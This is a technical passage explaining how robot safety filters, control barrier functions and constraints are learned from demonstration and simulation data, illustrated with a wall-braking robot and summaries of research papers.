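# Learning safety constraints and safety filters from data for neural network robot policies

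## Failure sets, safe sets and safety filters

A safety filter is a part of a robot's control software that checks each action before the motors carry it out and replaces any action that would lead to harm. For about two decades, control engineers have built these filters from equations of motion and hand-written rules about what the machine must avoid. Researchers now also learn parts of the filter from data, for two reasons. First, neural networks control a growing number of robots, and nobody can tell from a network's weights that it will never do damage. Second, many harms are hard to put into a formula. Collisions can be defined by geometry, but *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) lists spills, breakages and toppled items as failures that are hard to model. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri,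 Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over.

The data that fill the gap come from demonstrations by people who avoided the harm, logs of past runs, and trial runs done mostly in simulation. A few ideas from control theory, none of which requires a neural network, explain what these data can supply.

### Having failed and being bound to fail

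The *state* of a robot is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that is enough to predict what happens next. The *action* is what the robot sets at each control step, within the limits of its motors. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Engineers usually add a disturbance to this rule to represent wind, worn motors and errors in the model. The *policy* is the function, here a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action.

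A wheeled robot drives straight at a wall. Its state consists of its distance $d$ to the wall and its speed $v$ towards it. Its action is the commanded acceleration $u$, which ranges from $-a$ (full braking) to $a$. Under its dynamics, $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and $v$ changes at the rate $u$.

The *failure set* is the set of states in which the harm has already happened, here $d \le 0$. A robot can be outside it and still be lost. Full braking from speed $v$ takes $v/a$ seconds and covers $v^2/(2a)$ metres, so at $v = 2$ m/s with $a = 2$ m/s² the robot needs 1 m to stop. At 0.9 m it has hit nothing, but no action can save it any more, and it will reach the wall at about 0.6 m/s. The states with $d < v^2/(2a)$, together with the failure set, form the *unsafe set*: the states from which failure can no longer be avoided whatever the robot does. Control theorists also call it the backward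 reachable tube, because they compute it by working backwards from the failure set. Its complement is the *safe set*. (On the exact boundary the robot comes to rest touching the wall; the formulas below count that as safe.)

Robot safety is difficult because of the gap between the two sets. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, describe a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. Nothing happens at that moment, but the car may already be unable to stay on the road. A rule that checks only for immediate harm would allow the steering error.

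The failure set depends on where the wall is, while the unsafe set also depends on the robot's brakes. With $a = 1$ m/s², the robot needs 2 m to stop instead of 1 m, so the unsafe set is larger even though the failure set is unchanged.

A set of states is *forward invariant* under a policy if every run that starts in the set stays in it from then on. If such a set contains no failure state, the policy is safe from every starting point in the set. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give a trivial example. In a static environment, the collision-free states at rest form such a set because the robot can remain there by never moving, but a robot that never moves is of little use. The aim is therefore to find a failure-free invariant set as close as possible to the whole safe set. Much of the literature uses "safe set" for any invariant set that avoids failure, but here the term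 always means the largest one.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

A filter needs a test that it can apply to one action at one moment, without a search through all possible futures. A *control barrier function* (CBF) supplies one. It is a function $h$ of the state $x$, at least zero on the set to be kept and negative outside it, for which some allowed action always satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -k\,h(x),$$

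where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the action $u$, and $k$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the set $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. If the robot obeys the inequality at every moment, $h$ at time $t$ is never below $h(0)\,e^{-kt}$, so it cannot become negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the condition more generally, with any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero in place of multiplication by $k$. They also give a converse: under mild conditions, if any controller at all can hold the robot in a bounded, closed set, then the function that describes this set is a CBF.

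For the wall, the natural choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop,

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Its rate of change is $-v - vu/a$. Put into the inequality and solved for $u$, with the robot moving towards the wall, this gives

$$u \le a\left(\frac{kh}{v} - 1\right).$$

Full braking, $u = -a$, satisfies this wherever $h \ge 0$. So $h$ is a valid CBF for every positive $k$.

The filter should interfere as little as it can. Ames and colleagues therefore look for the action closest to the one that the policy $\pi$ proposes:

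$$\min_u \tfrac12 \lVert u - \pi(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -k\,h(x).$$

When the action enters the dynamics linearly, as forces and torques do, the constraint is linear in $u$ and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which standard solvers can solve fast enough to run at every control step. The wall example needs no solver, because the answer is the smaller of the policy's acceleration and the bound above.

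Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, so that $h = 0.5$ m. With $k = 1$ the bound is $-1.5$ m/s², so the filter requires at least that much braking. With $k = 4$ the bound is zero and the robot may coast. Both settings keep the robot off the wall, but the filter intervenes earlier with the smaller $k$. If the policy coasts, braking begins where $h = v/k$, which at this speed is 3 m from the wall for $k = 1$ and 1.5 m for $k = 4$.

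Plain distance, $h = d$, does not work as a control barrier function (CBF) here because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain $u$. The inequality reduces to $v \le kd$, which the robot's current action cannot affect at that moment. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s with $k = 1$, the inequality is false whatever the robot does. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes a *candidate* CBF, any smooth function that is at least zero only where no harm has happened, from a *valid* one, for which someone has verified that an allowed action exists everywhere on the claimed set. The invariance theorem covers only valid CBFs, but Kim argues that papers often prove the theorem, use a candidate and report safety.

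Kim also measured the effect in simulation, with ten round obstacles in a 10 m by 10 m space and 100 random trials per setting. A robot with inertia, required only to keep its predicted position free of collision, crashed in 87–93% of trials. The same kind of rule produced no collisions on a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, or on a three-joint arm under the same idealization. These robots stop as soon as the command is zero, so almost any rule appears to work on them. For a learned filter, avoiding collisions on a slow arm in a still scene is therefore weak evidence for the barrier behind it.

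The standard repair for plain distance is the high-order barrier, which treats $v \le kd$ as a new limit and applies the barrier condition to $kd - v$, whose rate of change does contain the action. Holding a robot on the line $v = kd$ takes braking of $kv$, which for $k = 4$ and 2 m/s is 8 m/s², four times what the example robot can produce. In Kim's simulations, the high-order filter had no collisions at any speed limit tested when both gains were 2 or less, but with both at 5 and a speed limit of 3 m/s, 82% of trials ended in a collision. A badly chosen $k$ can therefore make an otherwise sound barrier invalid, and zero collisions in a hundred trials would not prove that a barrier is valid.

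### The safety value function and the switching filter

School physics gives $h$ for the wall, but for most robots nobody can write $h$ down. The general method starts from a *margin function*, which is negative exactly on the failure set and measures how near failure is now. For the wall, the margin is $d$ (again counting contact with the wall as safe). The *safety value function* $V$ is the lowest margin the robot will meet in future if it acts as safely as it can. Here the safest action is to brake fully from now on. The lowest distance is then $d - v^2/(2a)$, so $V$ is the same function as $h$. At 0.9 m and 2 m/s, $V$ is $-0.1$ m, so the robot is 0.1 m short of the distance it needs to stop. More generally, Hsu and colleagues note that $V$ is a valid CBF for the whole safe set wherever it is smooth.

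One can compute $V$ on a grid covering the state space by working backwards in time with an update called the safety Bellman equation. The resulting filter is as permissive as possible, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A seven-joint arm has fourteen, an angle and a speed for each joint, and objects on the table add more. This is the main technical reason for training a network to approximate $V$.

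Ames and colleagues reduce computation by fixing a single evasive manoeuvre in advance, such as braking or swerving, but accept a smaller safe set. They score each state by the smallest safety margin the robot would have during that manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre for the wall were gentle braking at 1 m/s², the filter would be safe, but it would keep the robot 2 m away at 2 m/s when 1 m would be enough. Predictive safety filters instead plan, at every step, a short escape route into a small region known to be safe, and allow the policy's action if such a route would still exist afterwards.

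Once $V$ is available, the simplest filter is a *switching filter*, which predicts the next state under the proposed action. If $V$ is at least zero at that state, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it switches to a *backup policy*, such as full braking.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) tests both designs on the wall problem. The vehicle starts 8 m from the wall at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², but its policy never brakes. The switching filter does nothing until the vehicle is 3.6 m from the wall, its full stopping distance, and then brakes as hard as it can. The barrier filter with $k = 2$ intervenes earlier, at 6.6 m by the formula above, but slows the vehicle more smoothly. Both filters prevent a collision.

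On other machines, intervening late can also make the motor command chatter. Wabersich and colleagues test this on a pendulum whose policy pushes at full torque in alternating directions for the first six seconds. With a switching filter built on a small hand-made invariant set, the command jumps between the two policies as the backup policy pulls the pendulum back inside the set and the original policy pushes it to the edge again. Using the grid-computed $V$ enlarges the permitted region and reduces the chatter. A barrier filter eliminates the chatter but permits a smaller region than the grid does. A predictive filter is both permissive and smooth but needs several orders of magnitude more computation. Computing the grid took about a minute on a laptop for the pendulum, which has two state variables.

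### A budget in place of a boundary

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually treats safety differently. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le B,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ a cost for harm, $B$ a budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over runs. Algorithms commonly solve it by Lagrangian training, which subtracts the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight.

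*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CMDP's guarantee is weaker than forward invariance because it only limits an average. If $c$ counts one for each crash, a budget of 0.01 permits a crash in one run out of a hundred, and that could be any run. This may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it would not be for a car. The advantage of a CMDP is that it requires only a way to count harm, without $h$, $V$ or equations of motion.

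In Kim's crowd-navigation test, a barrier filter reduced collisions more than a training penalty did. A policy trained in the ordinary way collided in 19.4% of 500 simulated episodes with 20 moving obstacles. Penalizing violations of a barrier condition during training lowered the rate to 15.6%. Adding a barrier filter to the ordinary policy instead lowered it to 10.8%, and using both lowered it to 9.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to several constraints competing for limited actuation and to the gap between continuous-time theory and a controller that acts ten times a second.

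### What the data can supply

Any of four parts may be missing, and each calls for its own kind of data.

If nobody can write down the failure set, a network can learn it from demonstrations that obey the unstated constraint. This method, called *constraint inference*, compares what the demonstrator did with what would have earned more reward. For example, if careful drivers keep going round a patch of ground when the straight line across it is shorter, the patch is probably in the failure set. The method needs demonstrations from people who respect the constraint, and some account of their other goals.

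**The safe set.** Given the failure set, the next step is to learn $h$ or $V$ to identify the states from which failure is inevitable. The data are recorded trajectories, states labelled safe and unsafe, or simulator runs. Hsu and colleagues observe that networks trained only on whether a failure occurred converge slowly, because failures are rare and the network learns nothing until one happens. A margin gives a graded signal at every step, so the network also learns from near misses.

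Even with a good estimate of the safe set, a safety filter needs a way to choose the replacement action. Many learned filters pair a *safety critic*, a network that predicts how safe the future will be after a given action, with a backup policy trained to pick the action that the critic rates safest. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) passes any action that the critic accepts. Otherwise it searches for the nearest acceptable action in a fixed number of small steps, and uses the backup policy if it finds none. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses a different design for a robot hand, in which a network adds a correction to the proposed action and is trained to keep that correction small. Both filters need many trial runs, including failures, so in practice they need a simulator.

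A **constrained policy** is trained under a safety limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The training data are trial runs scored for both reward and cost, or a fixed log of such runs.

Every error in a learned constraint carries over to the safe set learned from it, and errors in both carry over to the learned filter. The theorems in the earlier sections also do not automatically apply, because they require a function that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, whereas a trained network satisfies it approximately on its training examples. Hsu and colleagues state that filters built on neural critics come with no guarantees, however useful they are in practice.

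### Wrong answers and changed conditions

A learned filter can make two kinds of error: *false acceptance*, which lets a dangerous action through, and *false refusal*, which blocks a safe one. Suppose a network has learned to intervene at 0.8 m when the robot drives at 2 m/s. At 0.9 m it accepts coasting, and the robot crashes. A network that has learned to intervene at 1.5 m refuses coasting at 1.4 m, even though the robot could coast for a while and still stop.

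A designer can trade false acceptances for false rejections by moving the threshold. One way to set it is conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples. Neither error rate means much alone, because a filter that refuses everything has no false acceptances. As an example of excessive caution, Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that abandoned merges into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

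Error rates also hold only for conditions like those in the data. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions that produced the data and those the robot encounters in use. Four kinds matter here. The differences between them can be seen in the example of the wall robot, with a filter fitted to runs at up to 2 m/s.

| Shift | What happens to the wall robot | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
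| New states | It arrives at 3 m/s | It needs 2.25 m to stop, and no training run covered that speed |
| Changed dynamics | A wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s² | The 1 m stop becomes 2 m |
| Changed appearance | Glare makes the camera overestimate the distance | The correct rule runs on a wrong number |
| Changed constraint | Someone puts a vase 0.5 m in front of the wall | The robot must stop half a metre sooner |

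New states are the hardest of these to avoid, since the filter itself can produce them. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that an intervention departs from what the demonstrators did and can push the robot into situations the demonstrations barely cover. The filter keeps the robot safe for the moment, but the policy then has to continue from a state for which it had little or no training data.

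A change in a robot's dynamics leaves the true failure set intact but invalidates the safe set built on it. This can be hard to notice because the scene may look exactly as before. Qadri and colleagues show that constraint inference tends to recover the unsafe set of the demonstrator's own machine, so even a learned "constraint" may fail to transfer to a robot with weaker brakes.

Engineers who certify machines deal with all this by writing down the conditions under which the safety claim holds, called the *operational design domain*. Hess and colleagues stress that a filter enforces safety inside that domain but does not show that the domain is complete. For a filter derived from equations, the list of conditions is at least explicit, such as a maximum wind speed or a minimum grip. For a learned filter, much of the list is implicit in the training data. The shifts also occur together. For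 example, water on the floor lengthens the stopping distance and reflects the ceiling lights into the camera.

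## Inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations

Constraint inference starts from the higher rewards that a demonstrator passed up. The learner needs safe demonstrations, a reward function for the demonstrator's goal, and a way to find out what else the demonstrator could have done. It then searches for a constraint under which the demonstrated behaviour earns the highest reward of any allowed behaviour. Many researchers call this inverse constraint learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers an unknown reward from behaviour.

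### From forgone reward to a forbidden region

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers an unknown constraint by assuming that the demonstrator took the best safe path and that the learner knows the objective and the dynamics. Any path that the robot could have followed and that scores better on the objective must then violate the constraint somewhere. The learner samples many such paths, divides the space into cells, and labels each cell safe or unsafe so that no demonstrated path touches an unsafe cell and every sampled path touches at least one. Usually several labellings fit. A cell that is unsafe in all of them must belong to the true constraint, because the true constraint is itself one of these labellings. The method can miss parts of the constraint, but the parts it identifies this way are correct, up to the size of a cell.

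Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the strict rules with probabilities. In their model, a demonstrator follows an allowed path $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along the path and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all allowed paths. Forbidding a region removes paths from $Z$, which makes every remaining path more probable. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

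Suppose a driver can cross a patch of ground for a reward of $-1$ or go round it for $-3$. If nothing is forbidden, the detour has a probability of 12% under the model, so the chance of ten detours in a row is less than one in a billion. If the patch is forbidden, the detour is certain. But a single recording of someone crossing the patch would rule the constraint out, so the demonstrations must contain no violations.

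Each added ban makes the demonstrations look more probable, so this reasoning would eventually forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one forbidden state, action or feature at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. They tested the method on the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, using a reward learned from people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The method found the obstacle but also marked three free squares as forbidden. A lower stopping threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but risked forbidding more free squares.

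### The multi-task game

A grid of squares is no use for a robot with dozens of state variables. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace the squares with a neural network and use demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. A kitchen robot should not break a plate, for example, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method is a game between policies and a constraint, played in rounds:

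1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as it can while obeying the current constraint. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).
2. Train a network to give high values to the states that these policies visit and low values to the states in the demonstrations.
3. Take the network as the new constraint and go back to step 1.

A policy that cuts through a forbidden region visits states that no demonstrator visited. The network learns to score those states highly, and the next policy has to go round them. In symbols, step 2 looks for the constraint $c$ that maximizes

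$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\,J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c)\,\big],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the learned policy for task $k$, $\pi_k^E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total of $c$ over a run. The sum also takes in the policies from earlier rounds.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints produces a policy that, on average, earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint at most slightly more. The proof does not require the learned constraint to equal the true one. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the game recovered a speed limit and a position limit almost exactly from 20 demonstrations when the network was restricted to linear rules. When they added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the game no longer found the exact limits, but the resulting policy was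 still as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward.

When the demonstrations cover only one task, the game tends to produce a constraint that forbids whatever the demonstrator didn't do. Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where the robot could walk through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. A network trained on one of ten tasks placed walls where there were none, and these would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks, or taking the highest, did not help. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

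### Why the learned constraint is the unsafe set

Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, this game recovers the unsafe set rather than the failure set (for example, the walls of the maze).

They begin with a lemma that the same policies are best for two demonstrators who have the same goal and the same machine, even if one must avoid only the failure set and the other must avoid the whole unsafe set, which contains it. A policy that never fails cannot enter the unsafe set, because failure would follow, and a policy that avoids the unsafe set also avoids the failure set. For example, a driver told not to hit the wall will drive identically to one told never to come closer than the stopping distance, so no number of demonstrations can show which instruction a driver was given.

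The theorem then settles which set the game returns. It assumes exact solutions and *entropy regularization*, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that a policy takes every permitted path at least occasionally. In the first round nothing is forbidden, and the learned policy visits every state. The best possible classifier between its states and the demonstrator's is

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

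where $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ measure how often the learned policy and the demonstrator visit state $s$. The demonstrator's policy is also entropy-regularized, so it visits every safe state sometimes and an unsafe state never. The ratio is therefore finite throughout the safe set and infinite throughout the unsafe set. One round is enough.

The argument requires the demonstrations to cover every safe state. Real demonstrators do not visit them all, and any state they leave out also gets an infinite score. If the driver of the wall robot always brakes gently, at 1 m/s² when the brakes could manage 2 m/s², the data never show the robot closer than 2 m at 2 m/s. The learner then infers a 2 m limit at that speed, which reflects the driver's habits rather than what the brakes can do. Demonstrations of several tasks relax the coverage requirement, since only the pooled demonstrations have to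 cover the safe set. Disturbances can also make the learner mistake unsafe states for safe ones. Engineers compute the unsafe set for the worst possible wind or slip, but on a calm day a demonstrator may pass through part of it unharmed.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. The car rolls forward at a speed of 0.6. Its controls can change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in an agile version and 0.7 in a less agile one, and a disturbance pushes it by up to 0.6 along each axis. The obstacle is a circle of radius 1. When facing it, the agile car can back away at 0.9, faster than the strongest push of about 0.85, while the less agile car can back away at only 0.1. About 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals came from policies trained with knowledge of the obstacle, and the game ran for five rounds. For comparison,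 the researchers computed the true unsafe sets on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points.

The less agile car had a larger unsafe set in the grid solutions, and the inferred constraints resembled those solutions for both cars. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to thin coverage, which they could improve only by training another policy for each extra task. The theorem is stronger evidence than this small test on a simulated car with three state variables. The agile car's results also suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the difference between the two sets because they often tested on machines that can stop or turn almost at once, for which the sets are nearly the same.

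### Moving a constraint to another robot

An inferred constraint therefore depends on the robot that produced the demonstrations. If the wall robot with $a = 2$ m/s² supplied them, the learner will forbid every state with $d < v^2/4$. A robot with $a = 4$ m/s² needs only $v^2/8$ to stop. At 2 m/s, the rule keeps this second robot at least 1 m from the wall when 0.5 m would be enough. The rule is safe but stricter than necessary, and in a tight space it might leave the robot no permitted route.

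In the other direction, suppose the robot with $a = 4$ m/s² gave the demonstrations and a sluggish one with $a = 1$ m/s² uses the inferred constraint. If engineers treat the inferred set as a failure set and recompute which states the sluggish robot must avoid, they get the correct braking distance of 2 m at 2 m/s. Any state from which strong brakes cannot prevent a collision is also unsafe with weak brakes, so including it in the failure set does no harm. But if they use the inferred set in a safety filter as the boundary at which to brake, the sluggish robot starts braking at 0.5 m and hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s.

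Qadri and colleagues expect some excess caution even after such a recomputation if the demonstrator's robot was only moderately agile. Their assumptions seem to rule this out. They assume that the less agile robot's unsafe set contains the more agile robot's, so a less agile robot that stays in its own safe set never enters the more agile robot's unsafe set.

They also propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint on each of several machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. If the machines differ only in braking power, this returns the constraint of the one with the best brakes. It would help more with machines that have different strengths, for instance one that stops quickly and one that turns quickly.

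Another option is to restrict what the constraint can depend on. If the network receives the distance to the wall but not the speed, it cannot encode a stopping distance. A demonstrator who sometimes creeps right up to the wall then shows that every positive distance is allowed, so only the wall remains forbidden. In a related test, *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) learned a rule for keeping a distance from a wall and transferred it to a new wall, but the test changed only the surroundings, not the dynamics. The puzzle-solving method of Chou and colleagues does generalize across dynamics. The failure set is one of the labellings that fit the data, so any cell that the method marks as unsafe with certainty belongs to it. However, the learner must know the dynamics of the demonstrator's machine.

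### What demonstrations leave open

No method can learn much about places that the demonstrator had no reason to visit, so it may miss a real constraint there. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry banned diagonal moves up and to the left, but the goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made such a move even without the ban. The absence of these moves was therefore little evidence of a constraint, and the method never found it. In a safety filter, a missed constraint leads to false acceptances once a new task makes the forbidden action attractive.

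Constraint inference can also make the opposite error and forbid a harmless place. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulated two kinds of traveller on a 6 × 6 grid. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten trajectories of each kind, the method identified the water but also banned several dry squares that no traveller had visited. Over 50 repetitions, about 13% of the squares it banned were free, and it missed about 4% of the forbidden ones. False bans became rarer with more demonstrations.

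An unknown reward adds further ambiguity, because someone who avoids a muddy field may be forbidden to enter it or may just dislike mud. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods assume a known reward and look for the smallest constraint that fits. Adding the constraint to the reward as a penalty does not avoid the problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that such a combined reward can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the original setting but is not guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics or constraints.

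Other robots' behaviour can hide a constraint or reveal it. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies pairs of robots that carry an object together, one of which has a limited joint. The other robot may compensate so well that the limit never shows in the pair's combined motion. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, study a more favourable case, in which the observed robots run safety filters. Their method infers the constraint from the filtered actions while the robots are moving. They prove that the estimate converges under stated conditions and test the method on four-legged robots.

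The simplest remedy is to demonstrate more tasks, but identifying a constraint uniquely can take a great many. Kim and colleagues show that it requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must limit what every demonstrator does. A 6 × 6 grid with five possible moves has 180 such pairs. They also prove a weaker but more practical result. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, enough demonstrated tasks will make the learned policies nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average. The number required grows with the square of the desired precision, and policies that are safe on average can still be unsafe on an unusual task.

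### Asking for the most useful demonstration

A learner that can choose its demonstrations needs fewer of them. The method for choosing them uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold for any path that has the lowest cost among the permitted paths near it. Such a path is like a string pulled tight around a post, which bends only where the post pushes on it. If the known limits and the dynamics do not explain a bend in the path, an unknown constraint must touch the path there, and the direction of the unexplained push shows which way the constraint's boundary faces.

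Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, collect these points of contact and fit a *Gaussian process* to them, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. They draw several plausible versions of the constraint from this model and find the point on each version's boundary where the uncertainty is highest. They then choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should bend around the boundary at that point. They place the start and goal on either side of the bulge if the obstacle bulges outward there, or along a line that crosses the boundary if it curves inward. Since the shape isn't known in advance, they request both demonstrations, add them to the data and repeat.

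Qiu and colleagues compared this active method with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated wheeled vehicle with four state variables and three different obstacle shapes, they checked 2,500 points per shape. On the hardest shape, the active method misclassified 11 points, compared with 127 for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter with twelve state variables, the active method classified 99.2% of 27,000 points correctly, compared with 94.2% for random choice. Most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles, where a safety filter has to act. They also ran the method on a real seven-joint arm and reported fewer errors than with random choice, but gave no accuracy figures for it.

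The simulated demonstrations came from a numerical optimizer that minimized an objective known to the learner, whereas people would minimize it only roughly. The queries can also be risky. The experiments allowed a start or goal if the model gave it at least a 55% probability of being safe, and in one case only 30%. That is acceptable in simulation, but a person guiding a real arm would have to be free to refuse a query.

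### Learning without unsafe data

Another drawback of the game in rounds for real machines is that its policies break the constraint while they learn by trial and error. The ICSDICE method avoids new trials by learning from a fixed log, but the log has to include runs by policies that may have broken the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations.

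The method first trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next state, which gives an approximate model of the dynamics. It then trains a second network to represent the constraint, using two objectives. The first measures agreement with the KKT conditions along the demonstrations. To satisfy it, the network should rate demonstrated states as allowed, and the constraint should account for whatever the reward and dynamics don't explain about the path. The second objective compares the demonstrations with alternatives. Starting from a demonstrated state, the method adds random changes to the demonstrator's next few actions and predicts the outcome with the learned model, without ever running the changed actions on the robot. It scores each alternative by its reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come. If an alternative scores higher than the demonstrator's own actions, the method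 trains the constraint network to classify it as forbidden.

A lemma supports this step when the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the dynamics model is exact, and the estimate of future reward is the best that any safe continuation could achieve. Under these assumptions, every higher-scoring alternative breaks the constraint at some moment within those few steps. Otherwise the demonstrator could have taken it, continued safely and earned more, which contradicts optimality. An alternative that ends in a state from which failure is inevitable scores minus infinity and is therefore excluded, so in this ideal form the method identifies actual failures, unlike the game analysed by Qadri and colleagues. In practice the distinction is less clear, because training raises the average score over all the steps of an alternative, including those leading up to the failure.

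Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated two-dimensional mazes. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area the two cover. The average was 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, which also had the potentially unsafe data. A planner that used the learned regions spent less time inside the true forbidden region in all four mazes. In the maze with the largest improvement, the share of time steps in violation fell from 17.4% to 4.2%.

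The next experiments used five simulated walking, hopping and running robots. The new method learned its constraint from 50,000 recorded steps of safe behaviour, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps from weaker policies. Policies trained with the new constraints committed between 34.6% and 96.8% fewer violations. On a four-legged robot with a blocked region, the average fell from 82 to 15 violating steps in a run of 1,000, and the reward rose slightly. On three of the five robots, the safer policies earned less reward.

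Fifteen violations per thousand steps is still far from a safety guarantee. The method requires a known, differentiable reward, and the balance between the two objectives had to be tuned for each robot. It also uses simplified KKT conditions that treat each time step separately, because training with the full conditions was numerically unstable. A harder problem is that the dynamics model learns only from safe behaviour but has to predict what happens when the robot departs from it. The demonstrations may contain no data from which the model could learn to predict a skid or a fall.

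## Learning a control barrier function from recorded data

A demonstration records the expert's actions as well as the robot's states. The actions help in learning a control barrier function (CBF) $h$ because some allowed action must satisfy the barrier condition at each state, and the expert's action is an obvious candidate. If engineers know the dynamics, they can fit $h$ to a recording and test the condition at every recorded state without running the robot again.

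Robey, Hu and colleagues developed this approach in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) and proved conditions under which the learned function is a valid CBF. Many later methods keep most of the paper's training loss but change where the labels and actions come from.

### Three requirements and a loss

The method starts from the equations of motion and a list of expert states $x_i$ with the expert's actions $u_i$. It draws a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each expert state. Together the balls form the covered region, which must not overlap the failure set. The method then surrounds this region with a thin layer and samples states from the layer by computer. These samples need no actions, since nobody has to visit them. The learned function has to meet three requirements:

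1. At the expert states, $h(x_i) \ge \gamma_s$.
2. At the sampled states in the layer, $h(x_j) \le -\gamma_u$.
3. At each expert state and action, $\dot h(x_i,u_i) + k\,h(x_i) \ge \gamma_d$.

The three margins $\gamma$ are small positive numbers. The first two requirements put the edge of the kept set inside the covered region. The third requires the expert's action to satisfy the barrier inequality by a small margin.

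If $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, finding the weights is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle well. For a neural network it is not, so Robey and colleagues turn the requirements into penalties and minimize

$$\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda_s\sum_i\big[\gamma_s - h(x_i)\big]_+ + \lambda_u\sum_j\big[\gamma_u + h(x_j)\big]_+ + \lambda_d\sum_i\big[\gamma_d - \dot h(x_i,u_i) - k\,h(x_i)\big]_+ ,$$

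where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the $\lambda$s set the importance of each requirement, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. This shape of penalty is called a *hinge loss*. It costs nothing once a requirement holds, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

Without the last sum, the network would only be a classifier that separates safe from unsafe states, which need not be a CBF. The wall robot, for example, can brake at 2 m/s² and needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop. Suppose a classifier learns $h = d - v^2/4.44$, which puts the boundary at 0.9 m instead of 1 m for a speed of 2 m/s. It labels nearly every state correctly. But a CBF requires that some available control keep $h$ from falling on the boundary, and at that speed $h$ falls there at 0.2 m/s even under full braking, so the robot leaves the set and hits the wall. Robey and colleagues make this criticism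 of an earlier method that used a classifier trained on safe and unsafe states as a barrier.

### From samples to the whole region

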